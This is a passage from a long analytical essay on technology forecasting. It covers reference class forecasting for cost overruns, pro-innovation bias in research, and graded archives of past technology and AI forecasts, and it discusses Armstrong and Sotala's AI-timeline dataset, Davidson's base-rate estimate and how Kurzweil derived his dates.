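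The reply also criticised Lavagnon Ika's analysis of 161 projects, which supervisors had rated from 1 to 7. Ika counted ratings of 1 to 3 as failures and 4 to 7 as successes, so even random ratings would have produced more successes than failures. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that bias explains the overruns. The dispute continued in 2025, when Ika and Pinto's *The Rise and Fall of the Planning Fallacy* questioned the assumption that bias matters more than error.

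### Reference class forecasting

Planners can correct for past overruns without knowing what caused them, provided that the next project resembles the earlier ones. Reference class forecasting is a routine for doing this. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) describes it in three steps, which for a railway's cost work as follows:

1. The planners collect finished railways for which they know both the original estimate and the final cost.
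2. They calculate the percentage overrun of each one and arrange the results from lowest to highest.
3. They decide how much risk of an overrun they can accept, find the matching percentage in the list and add it to their own estimate.

*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives the example of a railway with an initial cost estimate of £4 billion. Its planners should add £1.6 billion, or 40%, to have an even chance of staying within budget, and £2.7 billion to reduce the risk of an overrun to 10%. A government with many projects might choose the smaller amount, since savings on some can pay for overruns on others, but a client with only one project usually wants a larger margin.

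In this version, the reference class consists of past forecasting errors. The method keeps the engineers' inside view of how much track and tunnel they need and scales up the resulting cost estimate. It therefore requires records of both predictions and outcomes. Such records existed for transport, but Flyvbjerg found no reference class forecast among the several hundred forecasts he and his colleagues had reviewed by 2006.

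The first practical use was in Edinburgh, where the engineering firm Ove Arup and Partners Scotland reviewed a plan for a tram line in October 2004. The promoters expected the line to cost £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies. Arup removed the contingency allowance, applied the British government's new percentages for rail, and estimated that the project would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. Arup warned that both figures were probably too low, because the percentages came from projects at the decision to build, a stage the tram had not yet reached.

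Edinburgh's tram opened in 2014, three years late, and cost £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices. The route had changed since the forecasts, so the comparison is rough. The outside-view forecast was closer than the promoters' figure but still far too low.

British guidance now requires planners to add such percentages, as Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) explain in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*. Flyvbjerg told Forster that a dozen independent evaluations support the accuracy of reference class forecasting. In one of them, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared it with other methods on real construction projects, and it performed best for both cost and time. This is better evidence than the Edinburgh case, and it concerns accuracy as well as bias, but it applies to projects with plenty of close precedents.

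Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called the method a gross oversimplification because it covers every uncertainty with a single percentage. Flyvbjerg agreed that it simplifies but said that more detailed estimates do worse on average. Adding the same percentage to the estimates for two railways can remove a bias they share, but it can't identify which one will get into trouble. IT costs also have a long tail, so a small reference class may contain no disasters and make the next project look safer than it is.

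People can also learn to exploit the correction. *Planning for the planning fallacy* gives the example of contractors who cut their estimates by 20% because they know that officials will add 25%. They reduce a £100 million estimate to £80 million, and the addition brings it back to £100 million, which cancels the correction. The article also notes that percentages for one type of project may not suit another, even if both are bridges.

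An AI company could apply the method to its release dates if it had kept a record of its original forecasts, but no comparable record exists for AGI.

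## Research on pro-innovation bias in the study of new technologies

Researchers can use records of finished railways and software projects to compare forecasts with outcomes. Most new technologies have no similar record of what promoters promised and what users got, and Everett Rogers's account of pro-innovation bias helps to explain why.

### How the bias enters research

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers attributed pro-innovation bias partly to research funding. Government agencies and manufacturers that wanted to spread an innovation paid for much of the research on how innovations spread. Sponsors had often already chosen the product. For example, a maker of home computers wanted advice on selling them faster. Sponsors also hired the researchers as consultants and gave jobs to their students.

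The other cause was that successful products are easier to study. They leave thousands of users to interview, while people who rejected a product or gave it up are harder to find. Even researchers who chose their own subjects tended to pick innovations that were spreading quickly, because those looked more interesting. This resembles the example of the ten railways, where nobody could learn whether the estimates for the nine unbuilt lines were sound.

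Rogers thought that researchers had therefore learned little about why people reject innovations, abandon them or alter them, or about campaigns to stop harmful ones such as cigarettes. He also thought that researchers tended to blame individuals for problems that had other causes. He gave the example of a job-training scheme in Chicago that taught unemployed men to be punctual, with little success. Two psychologists found that only a quarter of the trainees owned an alarm clock or a wristwatch and suggested handing out clocks, but the people running the scheme refused.

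### Snowmobiles among the reindeer herders

One of Rogers's cases is the snowmobile, which ruined most of the Skolt Sami reindeer herders who adopted it in northern Finland. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto began living with the Skolt Sami in 1958, a few years before snowmobiles arrived. Two herders in the district bought one in the winter of 1962–63. By 1971 nearly all of the 72 households had at least one, and a shopping trip to Norway that used to take three days by sled took five hours.

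The noise and smell of the snowmobiles frightened the reindeer, which became half wild and had fewer calves. The herders also slaughtered animals to pay for the machines, which cost about $1,000 each and another $425 a year to run. The average herd fell from 52 animals to 12. About two-thirds of the households gave up herding, and most of those found no other work. One family that had bought a snowmobile early ended up with a third of all the reindeer in the community.

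A study that counted only buyers would have recorded the snowmobile as a success. Pelto could see the harm because he had been there before the snowmobiles arrived and kept returning. But he studied one small community and had no similar community without snowmobiles for comparison, so it is uncertain how much of the decline they caused. The first buyers gained and others followed them, and Pelto suggested that the herders did not resist the snowmobile because they never had a chance to weigh the consequences together.

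### Rogers's remedies

Rogers proposed five changes to research on innovations:

1. Study an innovation while it is spreading, before anyone knows whether it will succeed.
2. Compare a successful innovation with one that failed in the same community.
3. Accept that people may have good reasons to reject, abandon or alter an innovation.
4. Examine who decided to promote it and what it replaced.
5. Ask people why they adopted it.

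The first remedy, studying an innovation as it spreads, would help forecasters most because it removes the temptation to choose only successful innovations to study after the fact. But when Rogers and his colleagues did this, the innovation's promoters used the early findings to improve their campaign, which changed the process under study.

The fifth remedy can reveal motives for adoption that have little to do with usefulness. Studies of American health departments found that many adopted new programmes for prestige. A company may buy AI tools for the same reason, in which case its purchase is weak evidence of whether the tools work.

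Rogers also wanted some studies with an "anti-innovation bias" to balance the literature. That might work overall, but a forecaster who relied on one of those studies would only swap one bias for another. J. D. Eveland, whom Rogers quotes, saw nothing inherently wrong with favouring innovation, since many new products are good by almost any standard. Rogers partly agreed, but thought researchers still had to understand how an innovation looked to the people deciding whether to use it.

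### Counting the missing studies

Rogers last made a careful count in 1968, when only 38 of nearly 1,500 publications on the spread of innovations (less than 3%) dealt with the innovations' consequences. His impression in 1983 was that little had changed.

For *Unintended and Undesirable Consequences of Innovation*, Sveiby, Gripenberg and colleagues searched a large database for articles with "innovation" in the title. They found 26 that studied undesirable consequences, about one in a thousand, and concluded that the proportion had not changed since the 1960s. They also surveyed authors about why it was so low. The respondents gave most weight to researchers' own pro-innovation bias and the interests of their funders. These answers are informed opinion and do not test either explanation.

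The claim that nothing has changed since the 1960s is doubtful. Gripenberg, Sveiby and Segercrantz (2012), in *Challenging the Innovation Paradigm*, attribute a figure of 0.2% to Rogers, not 3%. They may have taken it from a different tally in his book that counts individual findings instead of publications. Rogers also counted studies of both good and bad consequences.

A larger problem is that the search missed research on harm that doesn't use the word "innovation". Gripenberg and her co-authors acknowledge that it left out work on climate change and nuclear waste. They think it is dangerous to separate research on harm from research on innovation, because people who promote innovations then don't have to read about the damage innovations cause. The count is good evidence that innovation specialists rarely study harm, but it doesn't show that nobody studies it.

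Godin (2013), in *The Unintended Consequences of Innovation Studies*, places the bias in historical context. For centuries "innovator" was an insult, and in 1548 Edward VI of England threatened innovators with prison. In the twentieth century the word became praise, and a new field of research advised governments on how to get more innovation. Godin objects that this field starts with innovation as the solution instead of with a problem to solve. It also neglects imitation, although a poor country may gain more from copying existing technology than from inventing its own.

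Benoît Godin and Dominique Vinck collected alternatives to pro-innovation bias in their book *Critical Studies of Innovation* (2017). Its chapters cover subjects such as the withdrawal of pesticides, resistance to new technology and companies that choose to innovate more slowly. Barbara Bok reviewed the book favourably but objected that critics of innovation also leave things out, and that the book hardly discusses how they might notice their own omissions.

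None of this work gives forecasters a percentage to subtract from promised benefits, comparable to the one planners can add to the estimated cost of a railway. Research that ignores failures is one-sided whether failures are common or rare, so its bias does not show how often new technologies fail.

### How promises attract money

Rogers wrote about innovations that people could already buy. Sociologists of expectations study promises about technologies that don't exist yet, and their main claim is that such promises help determine what gets built. Harro Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that promises turn into requirements. Suppose researchers say a new material could make batteries twice as good. If a ministry believes them and pays for a laboratory, doubling battery performance becomes the laboratory's target. Rival countries may then fund their own laboratories to avoid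 falling behind.

Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, describe a repeating cycle of promises and funding. Funding frees a project from having to prove its worth at once, but it also obliges the researchers to show progress. If the results are only partial, they need a new promise to keep their funding. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, think that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody can yet point to its usefulness. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, brought this research together.

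The cycle differs from strategic misrepresentation because it does not require anyone to lie, and the people who know most need not be the most hopeful. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied missile guidance, found that the engineers closest to the work were less certain of the guidance systems' accuracy than the people who managed or relied on the programmes.

AI companies depend on expectations in this way. Thoughtworks' *Is AI governance even the right conversation?* reports that OpenAI lost $1.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2026, so its investors must be counting on later gains. Pessimistic stories can attract attention too, and Audétat's *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (2022) examines why those about AI and disruption have spread so well. Investors can also take a warning that AI will soon replace most office workers as a sign that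 the product is powerful.

### Nuclear power and the paperless office

Nuclear power fits the cycle well. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". General Electric's research director had warned three years earlier that atomic power was much more expensive than power from ordinary fuels. The government helped pay for demonstration reactors, and in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for accidents. Expectations kept growing, and in the early 1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency forecast at least 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2000, but actual capacity that year was about 350 gigawatts.

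Governments spent money on nuclear power partly because it promised cheap electricity, but also because they wanted nuclear submarines and Cold War prestige. Strauss was right that nuclear power would work, since reactors supplied about a sixth of the world's electricity in 2000, but he underestimated its cost.

In a study of promises about genetics and nuclear energy, Joly and Le Renard (2021) observe that promises can make a technology seem necessary and lead many separate organisations to support it. In the 1990s, French and German companies designed a new reactor that was to lead a "nuclear renaissance". The French utility EDF began building one at Flamanville in 2007 and planned to finish in 2012 for €3.3 billion. EDF connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024, after spending about four times the planned amount.

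The paperless office fits the cycle less well. In 1975 *Business Week* asked experts about the office of the future. George Pake, who ran a Xerox research centre, expected that within twenty years he would have a screen and keyboard on his desk for calling up documents. He wasn't sure how much printed paper he would still want. A consultant in the same article expected business use of paper for records to be falling by 1980.

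Pake described the machine accurately, but paper use rose for decades because computers and cheap printers made printing easy. In *The Myth of the Paperless Office* (2001), Abigail Sellen and Richard Harper reported that introducing email increased an organisation's paper use by about 40% on average. Office paper use in the United States began to fall in the 2000s. The forecasters had foreseen the technology and the eventual fall in paper use, but not how people would use computers in the meantime. Companies could buy computers and judge for themselves, so the error probably came more from a poor understanding of office work than from a need to keep research funded.

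### The argument that AI will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case that AI will also take a long time to change society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications. Each progresses at a different speed, and adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines, and the gains took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures.

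Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy came from cases doctors had already spotted.

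Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. In their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they called this the median outcome and said they had not tried to attach probabilities to it. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term includes technologies with major effects. Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, objects that anything on the scale of electricity seems fairly abnormal.

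The thesis that AI is a normal technology concerns adoption, so the quality of the latest model is a poor test of it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warn readers not to accept the thesis merely because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. By the same reasoning, AI's later success with long-unsolved mathematical problems doesn't refute it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the argument and expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They criticise people who assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, will overcome every obstacle. They find this assumption among many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and his co-authors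 want to know whether trials could be made faster.

Their argument takes an outside view, using earlier general-purpose technologies as the reference class. That class is small, and AI differs from its members in ways that could matter. Electricity needed new wiring and new factories, while most AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. AI might also help organisations reorganise themselves, which electric motors could not do. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, thinks the framework holds unless there is a sharp break with the past, for instance because AI begins to automate AI research. Many of the shortest timelines assume this, although Narayanan doubts that any laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

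### How fast people have adopted AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor question whether AI has spread unusually fast. They cite a survey which found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, which produces text or images, by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and that most people used AI rarely, with use making up between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours.

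Later figures show the same gap between how many people use AI and how much they use it. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. According to Thoughtworks, business adoption passed 50% in 2026 on an index compiled by the payments company Ramp. Ramp's customers may be keener on technology than other firms, and a firm can count as an adopter even if only a few of its employees use AI. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* (2026) cites a global survey of workers by the accounting firm PwC in which only 14% used generative AI daily and 6% used AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision.

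These figures contradict any claim that people have been slow to try AI, but they are consistent with the claim that organisations are slow to rebuild their work around it. The second claim is the one that matters for AI's larger effects. However, light use today is weak evidence that people won't use AI more heavily later.

### Dismissing technologies that succeed

In a 1995 *Newsweek* article, the astronomer Clifford Stoll mocked predictions of online shopping and online newspapers, pointing out that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. Even if this was true, it was a poor guide to the next twenty years. According to *The Economist* in 1999, the consulting firm McKinsey made a similar mistake in the early 1980s, when it told AT&T that about 900,000 mobile phones would be in use worldwide by 2000. By 1999 the world was adding that many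 subscribers every three days.

Rejecting a good technology can also do great harm. Rogers gives the example of scurvy, which killed huge numbers of sailors. An English captain showed in 1601 that lemon juice prevented it, but the British navy did not routinely use citrus juice until 1795. Kapoor and his co-authors see a modern parallel in resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers.

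Doubters may be as prone to wishful thinking as promoters. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. But such hopes are not evidence against a view, whether readers hope that Narayanan and Kapoor are right or investors hope that AGI will come early.

People retell stories like those of Strauss and Stoll because the errors were very large, so a list of such stories can't show whether forecasters more often expect too much or too little. To find that out, researchers need collections of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out.

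## Scored collections of past technology and AI forecasts

Several researchers have graded collections of past technology forecasts, usually taking every checkable forecast from a set of old documents. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) examined a famous list of predictions for the year 2000. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) drew on many sources. Mullins, who worked on that study, later concentrated on forecasts of ten years or more in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers military technology.

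| Study | Forecasts graded | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations predicted in 1967 for 2000 | Experts gave an average rating of "okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 technology forecasts | The event missed its date by no more than 30% of the forecast's time span | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% further ahead |
| Mullins | 423 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and other subjects | The same 30% rule | 36% |
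| Kott and Perconti | 81 predictions from the 1990s for 2020 | Some country had a tested system, or one on sale or in trial use (partial credit allowed) | Average score of 76% |

Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 counts as correct if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. The military rule is much more lenient, since a forecast of a new weapon counts as correct if one country has tested the weapon, even if no army has bought it. Because the rules differ, readers can't use the percentages to rank the forecasters.

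### Predictions for the year 2000

Albright examined a list from *The Year 2000*, a book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. They named 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright's panel of eight experts gave high ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the spread of computers through business, and satellite broadcasts to homes. The panel rated human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives near the bottom.

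About 80% of the predictions about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because in 1967 its costs were already falling steadily and its capabilities were rising. The economist John Kay points out that we don't light cities with artificial moons or live in undersea colonies. He thinks someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much in most fields and too little only in electronics.

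Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) takes this to mean they expected more than 90 of the 100 innovations to arrive in time. He acknowledges that their wording allows a milder reading, but they would have been overconfident on that reading too.

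This is good evidence that two prominent futurists expected too much by 2000. But the grading could hardly have revealed forecasts that were too cautious, because the only date was the end of the century. An innovation that arrived in 1975 and one that arrived in 1999 both counted as successes.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in that period had come true or were on the way to doing so. Specialists did no better than other people. Predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which fits the story of the paperless office. This is not direct evidence of pro-innovation bias, because predictions about effects could be less accurate without being too optimistic.

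### Whether forecasts were too early

Fye and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the time span made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts over shorter time spans were more accurate, as were those that used quantitative methods such as extending a trend. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. Events were as likely to happen before the predicted date as after it.

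Carie Mullins, who co-wrote that study, led a larger one for the US Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055 of them. Forecasts were again more accurate when they relied on numerical trends rather than opinion, and when they covered shorter periods.

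Her 2018 study covered only forecasts of ten years or more, and the time span made no difference to the success rate. The rate was 34% for forecasts of exactly ten years and 37% for those of more than twenty. But the 30% rule allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast to miss by nine, so longer forecasts can have the same success rate with much larger errors. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, about the same as the whole collection, while economic forecasts had the lowest rate, 18%.

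Mullins also calculated signed errors and found that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. Together, her averages for each method imply that events happened about a year earlier than forecast. These results cover only the 236 events that had happened, so they are weaker evidence against a general bias towards early dates than they seem. The other 187, or 44% of the sample, had no arrival date and therefore no signed error. Some were economic or population figures that turned out wrong. But if a technology forecast for 1990 still didn't exist in 2018, the forecast was at least 28 years too early, and leaving out such cases makes the record look more balanced than it was. The 2013 finding probably has the same weakness.

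Expert forecasts had a success rate of only 17% in the 2018 study. The predicted events that did happen occurred about six years earlier than the experts had expected. However, nearly all of these forecasts came from a single study published in 1964 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, so the results reflect that study more than experts in general. Its wording was sometimes so loose that the predicted thing already seemed to exist. One forecast was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but American troops already had bazookas in 1942.

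Most old forecasts are loosely worded. Muehlhauser's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, written for Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2018 study, gives the example of a 1964 prediction that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Depending on how the phrase is read, a chess computer might qualify, or no machine might. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and that without a simple baseline method for comparison, nobody can tell whether a correct forecast was difficult or obvious. He was not convinced by Mullins's comparison with random guesses, which she calculated would succeed 21% of the time.

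### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti collected forecasts from five sources, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army graded them. Forecasts about sensors, communications, cyber warfare and command systems scored 87% on average, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 65%. Albright found a similar gap between computing and other fields.

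The lowest score, 50%, was for weapons that hit targets in the soldier's direct view, partly because the forecasters disagreed. One source predicted laser weapons on aircraft and another predicted there would be none, and the same happened with electromagnetic guns. These four statements made up nearly half the category and could not all be right.

A technology that nobody predicted could not lower anyone's score. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation because they consider failing to foresee a technology just as serious as predicting one that never arrives. All the collections in the table have this limitation. It hides cases in which forecasters expected too little, so it is harder to tell whether excessive optimism was the more common mistake.

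### What Simon and Minsky predicted

Most of the quotations that people use to show how badly experts misjudged AI come from two early AI researchers, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. Muehlhauser (2016), in a separate review of early AI forecasts, traced these quotations to their sources.

Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", a prediction often dated to a 1965 book. He meant what machines could technically do. In the same passage, he explained that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, and he expected them to still have plenty of work. Machines were nowhere near that capable in 1980. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match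 until 1997.

Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" researchers would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributed a more extreme prediction to him, that a machine would match an average person in three to eight years, but he denied having said it. The article is unreliable in other ways. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot as ready to explore the moon for months when it could barely navigate a straight corridor.

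In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978. By 1970, he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. His predicted date had moved 16 years later in eight years.

### How widespread the optimism was

Muehlhauser concluded that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that many people never shared it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In 1961 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, debated AI's prospects with Minsky and John McCarthy, another of the field's founders, and was not persuaded. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed criticism of the AI methods of the time, and Muehlhauser found the criticism largely correct.

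The earliest known survey, from 1972, collected predictions from 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field about when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. Nearly three-quarters were therefore more cautious than Simon, but the median prediction fell between 1992 and 2022, so it may also have been too early.

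After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive within decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn that inflated hopes could end in a collapse of support. Muehlhauser's review was not systematic, but it casts doubt on the claim that experts have repeatedly promised human-level AI within twenty years since the 1950s.

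### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The main evidence for that claim comes from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which draws on a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Two researchers had gathered the collection for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of the predictions, 95 gave a date for AI with mental abilities comparable to a human's.

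Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster gave such a year. If the forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The pattern was similar for 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts seemed to know no more than anyone else, and that recent forecasts might contain the same errors as the failed ones.

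They called the clustering weak evidence that experts prefer dates about twenty years away. It is even weaker evidence that the predicted date keeps receding, because that would require similar answers from people in many different decades. In a later version of the collection, 23 of 65 forecasts came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and if several people say "twenty years" in 2012, they are only agreeing on 2032.

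The 15 failed predictions were all too early, but that was the only kind of error that could be detected in 2012. Human-level AI did not exist yet, so any forecast whose date had passed was too early, and a forecast of 2060 could not yet be proved wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", the claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the claim failed.

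### Corrections to the dataset

The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet error after noticing that the published data did not divide people into those two groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) explained that he had coded the data and that a misunderstanding about what the coding meant had led to the false conclusion. He noted that Grace could find the error because the data were public.

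Grace's research group, AI Impacts, also removed duplicates and some entries that seemed to come from biased sampling. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers in the corrected collection, and six predictions from before 1980 were probably more optimistic than later ones. The forecaster's age had almost no correlation with the predicted wait (−0.017). If people based their predictions on when they expected to die, older forecasters should have predicted shorter waits.

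None of this shows which group is more accurate. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so AGI researchers may be optimistic partly because of who enters the field and partly because of what they learn there.

### Who gets into a collection

People who made public statements gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. A scientist who thinks human-level AI is far off has little reason to announce a date, and Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications gave none. Armstrong and Sotala's data also appear to count the 1972 survey as a single prediction, so its 67 respondents together have the same weight as one enthusiast.

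The people who published dates were not a varied group. By Muehlhauser's count, 23 of the 65 forecasts in the corrected collection came from the interviews, 18 from futurists who had got to know each other in the 1990s, many of them through the same mailing lists, and 5 from the first AI scientists. MIRI had paid for the search, and one of its founders belonged to the group of futurists. It had also created LessWrong, the website where most of the interviews appeared. A search that started among machine-learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts.

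The collection therefore probably overstates how optimistic AI researchers were as a group. It is better evidence about the people whose forecasts reached the public, and their forecasts may matter more if investors and governments listen mainly to them.

### Which past cases resemble AGI

An outside view of AGI needs a reference class, and each of the obvious candidates has a serious weakness. Failed AI forecasts are a reason to add years to any date a researcher gives today, but the clearest failures come from a few people in one period. The technology archives are a reason to trust forecasts about computing more than others, but most of the computing forecasts in them were about cheaper or more capable versions of existing machines.

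Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. They treat Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip, as a clear case of grind. Many forecasters have argued that AI will arrive when computers match the brain's processing power. Armstrong and Sotala object that this argument holds only if AI needs no new insight, which such forecasters often fail to show.

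"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012) claims that people are quite good at predicting how long grind (work that mainly needs sustained effort) will take, at least when the project is somebody else's. It cites Buehler and colleagues, but this is too generous, since the observers in their tutorial experiment were no more accurate than the people doing the work. The paper is more convincing when it argues that the timing of new insights is hard to predict. Its example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved in 2012. Mathematicians seldom predicted when it would be solved.

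The economist Robin Hanson used a much broader reference class, past economic revolutions, and argued from their timing that another one is due. Armstrong and Sotala tested his model by asking whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. They found that it conflicted with many plausible views of history. For instance, anyone who thinks the industrial revolution depended on a lucky accident can't treat its date as part of a regular pattern. Moore's law held up better under this test, since it seemed to depend on little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes.

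Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a more explicit base-rate estimate in 2021. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost. His reference classes included well-known mathematical conjectures and ambitious technologies that scientists were trying to build. From these he judged that the chance of success in 1956, the first year of serious research, was about 1 in 300, though he also considered 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 reasonable.

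He then adapted Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. Every year without AGI makes it look slightly harder, so the yearly chance falls from 1 in 300 to 1 in 301, then 1 in 302 and so on. After n years without success, this gives:

chance of AGI within the next m years = m ÷ (299 + n + m)

By the end of 2020, researchers had tried for 65 years without achieving AGI. The chance of AGI in the next 16 years, by the end of 2036, was therefore 16 ÷ (299 + 65 + 16), or about 4.2%. Starting from 1 in 100 gives 8.9%, and 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%.

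Davidson also tried versions that measure research effort or computing power instead of years. Both had grown quickly, so these versions count each coming year as many more attempts than an early year. Taking them into account, he settled on a probability of about 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

The estimate depends heavily on the reference class, since the choice of starting probability alone changes the answer sixfold. We can't yet tell from past forecasts which choice is right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field lacks resolved forecasts that would show how well calibrated its methods are.

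The simple version also doesn't account for partial progress. If today's systems don't count as AGI, its ten-year forecast fell from 2.7% at the end of 2020 to 2.6% at the end of 2026, even though AI improved enormously over that period. Davidson meant the method as a starting point for people to adjust using other evidence, and most of the disagreement about AGI is over how large that adjustment should be.

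## How Ray Kurzweil derived his dates for human-level AI and the Singularity

Ray Kurzweil is the best known of the forecasters who date human-level AI by comparing computers with the brain. He is an American inventor who built early machines for reading print aloud and recognising speech. Since 1999 he has predicted that AI will match human intelligence by 2029, as measured by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Since 2005 he has also predicted that the "Singularity", a period in which people merge with AI and technology changes too fast for an unenhanced person to follow, will come around 2045.

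Kurzweil set out the argument in his books *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He first studied computing trends to time his own inventions. In *AI escape velocity*, a 2024 interview with the venture capital firm Bessemer, he explains that he worked on reading machines in the 1970s and left speech recognition until the 1980s because it needed more computing power.

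### The curve of computing per dollar

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. The trend continued as engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

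His law of accelerating returns is meant to explain this. Better computers help engineers to design the next ones, and when one method runs out of room for improvement, another replaces it. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to the 2005 book, puts the first part into equations, where V is computing power per dollar, W is knowledge of how to build computers, and c₁ and c₂ are constants:

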